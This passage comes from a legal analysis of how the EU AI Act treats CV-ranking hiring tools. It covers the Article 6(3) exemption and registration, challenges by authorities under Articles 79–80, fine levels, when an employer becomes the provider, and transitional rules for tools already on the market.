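It is also unclear whether the duty to register already applies. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 49 is in Section 5, so Article 49(2) has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Yet it covers providers that have concluded their system is exempt under Article 6(3). That provision is in Section 1 and won't apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. The more sensible reading is that a provider needn't register an exemption from rules that don't yet apply, although the legislators should have said so.

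### How an authority can challenge the classification

Suppose a rejected applicant complains to a market surveillance authority about the CV tool, and the authority finds a database entry citing condition (d) and a website advertising "your best candidates, ranked" to employers. Under Article 80, the authority must evaluate a supposedly exempt system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk (European Commission, *Article 80*).

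The authority must base this evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) "and the Commission guidelines". The guidelines don't bind the courts, but this wording makes it hard for a national authority to ignore them. A vendor that disagrees with the guidelines will therefore probably lose before the authority and have to go to court.

If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it must require the vendor to bring the tool into compliance and take corrective action, and it may set a deadline. The vendor of the CV tool could either meet all the high-risk requirements or remove the ranking. The vendor must correct every affected system it has sold in the EU. If people use the tool outside the authority's own country, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states.

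If a vendor doesn't act adequately in time, Article 79 allows the authority to restrict or prohibit sales on its national market, or to have the product withdrawn or recalled. But Article 80 doesn't reopen past hiring decisions, so a successful complaint wouldn't get the applicant in 430th place an interview.

Other public bodies can obtain the provider's assessment. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating discrimination in hiring can ask the market surveillance authority for the documents it needs, and the authority must request them from the provider if necessary.

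### Honest mistakes, circumvention and fines

A vendor that made an honest mistake can correct it, but is liable to a fine under Article 80(4) if it misses the authority's deadline. If the vendor misclassified its tool "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, Article 80(7) makes it liable to a fine even if it corrects everything on time.

A vendor that makes an honest mistake may still be fined. Article 99(4) allows fines for breaches of a provider's duties under Article 16, and a vendor that wrongly treats its tool as exempt will usually have breached those duties from the first sale. But the correction period would lose much of its value if authorities routinely fined honest vendors that met the deadline. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes that the Act harmonises the criteria for setting fines. One of them, in Article 99(7), is whether the infringement was intentional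 or negligent.

The written assessment may show whether a vendor made an honest mistake or tried to circumvent the rules. One vendor might describe its scores openly, cite paragraph 108 and explain why it thinks the Commission reads condition (d) too narrowly. That vendor would still be wrong about profiling, but it would not have hidden anything. Another might remove the word "ranking" from its technical documentation while its sales staff demonstrate the ranking to customers, which would be good evidence of circumvention.

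A vendor that relies only on the recruiter's final decision is somewhere between these two. Its mistake is easier to excuse while the guidelines are a draft. If the final version keeps the Commission's position on human involvement, the vendor will find it harder to claim that it misunderstood the law.

Freshfields gives the maximum fine for breaching the duties of providers or deployers as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the lower of the two figures applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size of company. The difference is large:

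| Vendor | Annual turnover | Maximum for breaching provider duties | Maximum for misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €20 million | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Larger company | €1 billion | €30 million | €10 million |

The fines for misleading information cover replies to an authority's request. A vendor could therefore be fined if it left the scores out of an assessment that an authority had requested. The rule doesn't seem to cover a misleading entry that the vendor put in the database without a request.

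If a tool really is exempt, the penalty for a vendor that doesn't document its assessment or register the tool depends on national law. The list of breaches in Article 99(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its original form, doesn't mention Article 6(4) or 49(2), which impose these duties. The amended list in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* adds only certain duties under Article 25. Article 99(1) leaves member states to set penalties for other infringements.

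The rule is stricter for companies that the Commission's AI Office supervises. Under the amended Article 75, these include providers that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model and providers of systems integrated into very large online platforms. The AI Office can impose fines under Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision, including ones not on the list. A company that sells a hiring assistant built on its own language model could therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for failing to register it, while a competitor that builds the same product on someone else's model would normally face only the national penalty.

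### What the employer should check, and when it becomes the provider

The Commission encourages employers to check the EU database before buying a tool that a vendor calls exempt. This check is useful, but an entry shows only that the vendor has claimed the exemption. If the vendor registered the tool as performing a narrow procedural task but its brochure promises a ranked shortlist, the employer has a good reason to ask for the full assessment. The Act gives the employer no express right to see it, so it is better to ask before signing the contract.

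If the tool turns out to be high-risk, the employer also has a deployer's duties under Article 26 and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching them. The draft guidelines include no assurance of protection for an employer that relied on a wrong entry, although its good faith should count when an authority sets a fine.

An employer can also become the provider itself. Suppose it uploads the 500 CVs to a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking. The legal result depends on how the chatbot's vendor presents its product:

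- **The vendor consistently excludes recruitment.** The employer has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(1), it becomes the provider and takes on the duties that come with that role, including technical documentation and registration.
- **The vendor advertises the chatbot for screening applicants.** Recruitment is already part of its intended purpose, so the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is a deployer.
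- **The vendor presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.** On the Commission's reading the result is the same as if the vendor had advertised it for recruitment, but that reading is open to challenge.

When a customer becomes the provider, Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the original vendor to give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. The vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction takes on the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them, such as how the vendor chose and checked the chatbot's training data.

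It is less clear whether a single prompt is enough to change a system's purpose. An employer that writes a standard instruction for scoring CVs and has its recruiters use it for every vacancy has clearly chosen a new purpose. The case of one recruiter who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot against company policy is harder to classify, because it would be odd to say the employer adopted a purpose it had prohibited. That argument would be much weaker if managers didn't enforce the policy.

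### Tools already on the market

Many existing ranking tools may not need an exemption when the high-risk rules start, because Article 111(2) applies those rules to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39, the date of the first sale is what counts, so a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model to new customers.

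For the CV tool, the starting date is almost certainly 2 December 2027. The article refers only to "the date of application of Chapter III", which is careless drafting because the chapter's sections start on different dates. If a vendor first sells the tool on 1 December 2027, an employer that buys the unchanged tool in 2029 can still rely on the transitional rule. The rule covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so Article 26(11) wouldn't require the employer to tell applicants about the tool. Public employers lose this protection on 2 August 2030.

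The recital's terms "units" and "type and model" suit machines better than online software, where every customer may use the same copy and the vendor can change it overnight. Replacing the model that calculates the scores is probably a significant change, since it can reorder all 500 applicants, but correcting a spelling mistake in the menu is not. A vendor that wants to rely on Article 111(2) should keep a dated copy of its design documents and record what each update changes.

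The transitional rule doesn't affect the tool's classification. After a significant redesign, its vendor must meet the high-risk requirements or show that the redesigned tool is exempt.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The enforcement rules started to apply before the classification rules they enforce. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, and general enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for the rules then in force. Article 80 has also applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* page. But an authority can't yet order a hiring vendor to meet requirements that start in December 2027.

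Member states have been slow to designate national authorities, which was one of the EU's reasons for the postponement. Progress varies by country. Italy, for example, gave the market surveillance role to its National Cybersecurity Agency in a September 2025 law. A vendor that sells across the EU needs to check which authority is responsible in each country.

Authorities therefore can't test the final-decision argument under Article 80 before December 2027. A court might comment on it earlier in another kind of case, such as a contract dispute over a vendor's promise that its tool wasn't high-risk. For now, the closest judgment is the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, which concerns the GDPR. A vendor that wants an official view sooner can ask a national authority, because Article 70(8) allows authorities to give guidance and advice, particularly to smaller companies.

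### Whether vendors should judge their own case

The civil society organisations that opposed the exemption in 2023 objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. The reply is that a vendor has to put its reasons in writing, register its claim publicly and risk a fine if it is wrong. In Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer describes defining and documenting a system's uses as a "substantive legal responsibility", because the description directly determines the system's regulatory status. That supports the reply, but for the same reason a vendor might be tempted to word the description so that its system qualifies for the exemption.

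These safeguards should work fairly well against a vendor that registers, because it has publicly named one of four conditions and an authority can compare that claim with the product. The profiling rule makes this easier, since an authority can often tell from a product demonstration that the software scores people, without having to measure how much recruiters rely on the scores.

They work much less well against a vendor that claims its tool isn't on the Annex III list at all. That vendor has no duty to document its view under Article 6(4) or to register, and Article 80 covers only systems that a provider has classified as exempt under Article 6(3). Authorities would have to use their general market surveillance powers and find the tool through complaints, advertisements or their own inspections. A vendor can easily use the final-decision argument this way, by saying "a human decides,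 so we aren't high-risk" without naming any Article 6(3) condition. The database could therefore include the cautious vendors but miss the ones that most need checking.

Parliament's 2023 plan for vendors to notify an authority would have brought earlier scrutiny, but only of vendors that gave notice. Authorities would also have needed enough staff to read the notifications, and three years later many countries were struggling to set up any authority at all.

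Removing the exemption wouldn't end self-assessment in hiring. According to recital 43 of the Omnibus, outside certification bodies are currently relevant to only one kind of Annex III system, biometric systems. A vendor that accepts its CV tool is high-risk therefore also checks its own compliance, though against a much longer list of requirements.

The criticism is strongest on transparency, where the problem would be easy to fix. The legislators could restore the short public summary of the vendor's reasons. They could also require a vendor that sells software for one of the eight areas in Annex III, but considers its tool to be off the list, to keep a brief written explanation. This second change would put some burden on makers of harmless software, such as payroll programs, but a paragraph or two would usually be enough. Neither change would stop a vendor determined to avoid the rules,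 but an authority investigating a complaint would at least have a dated statement to compare with what the vendor told its customers.
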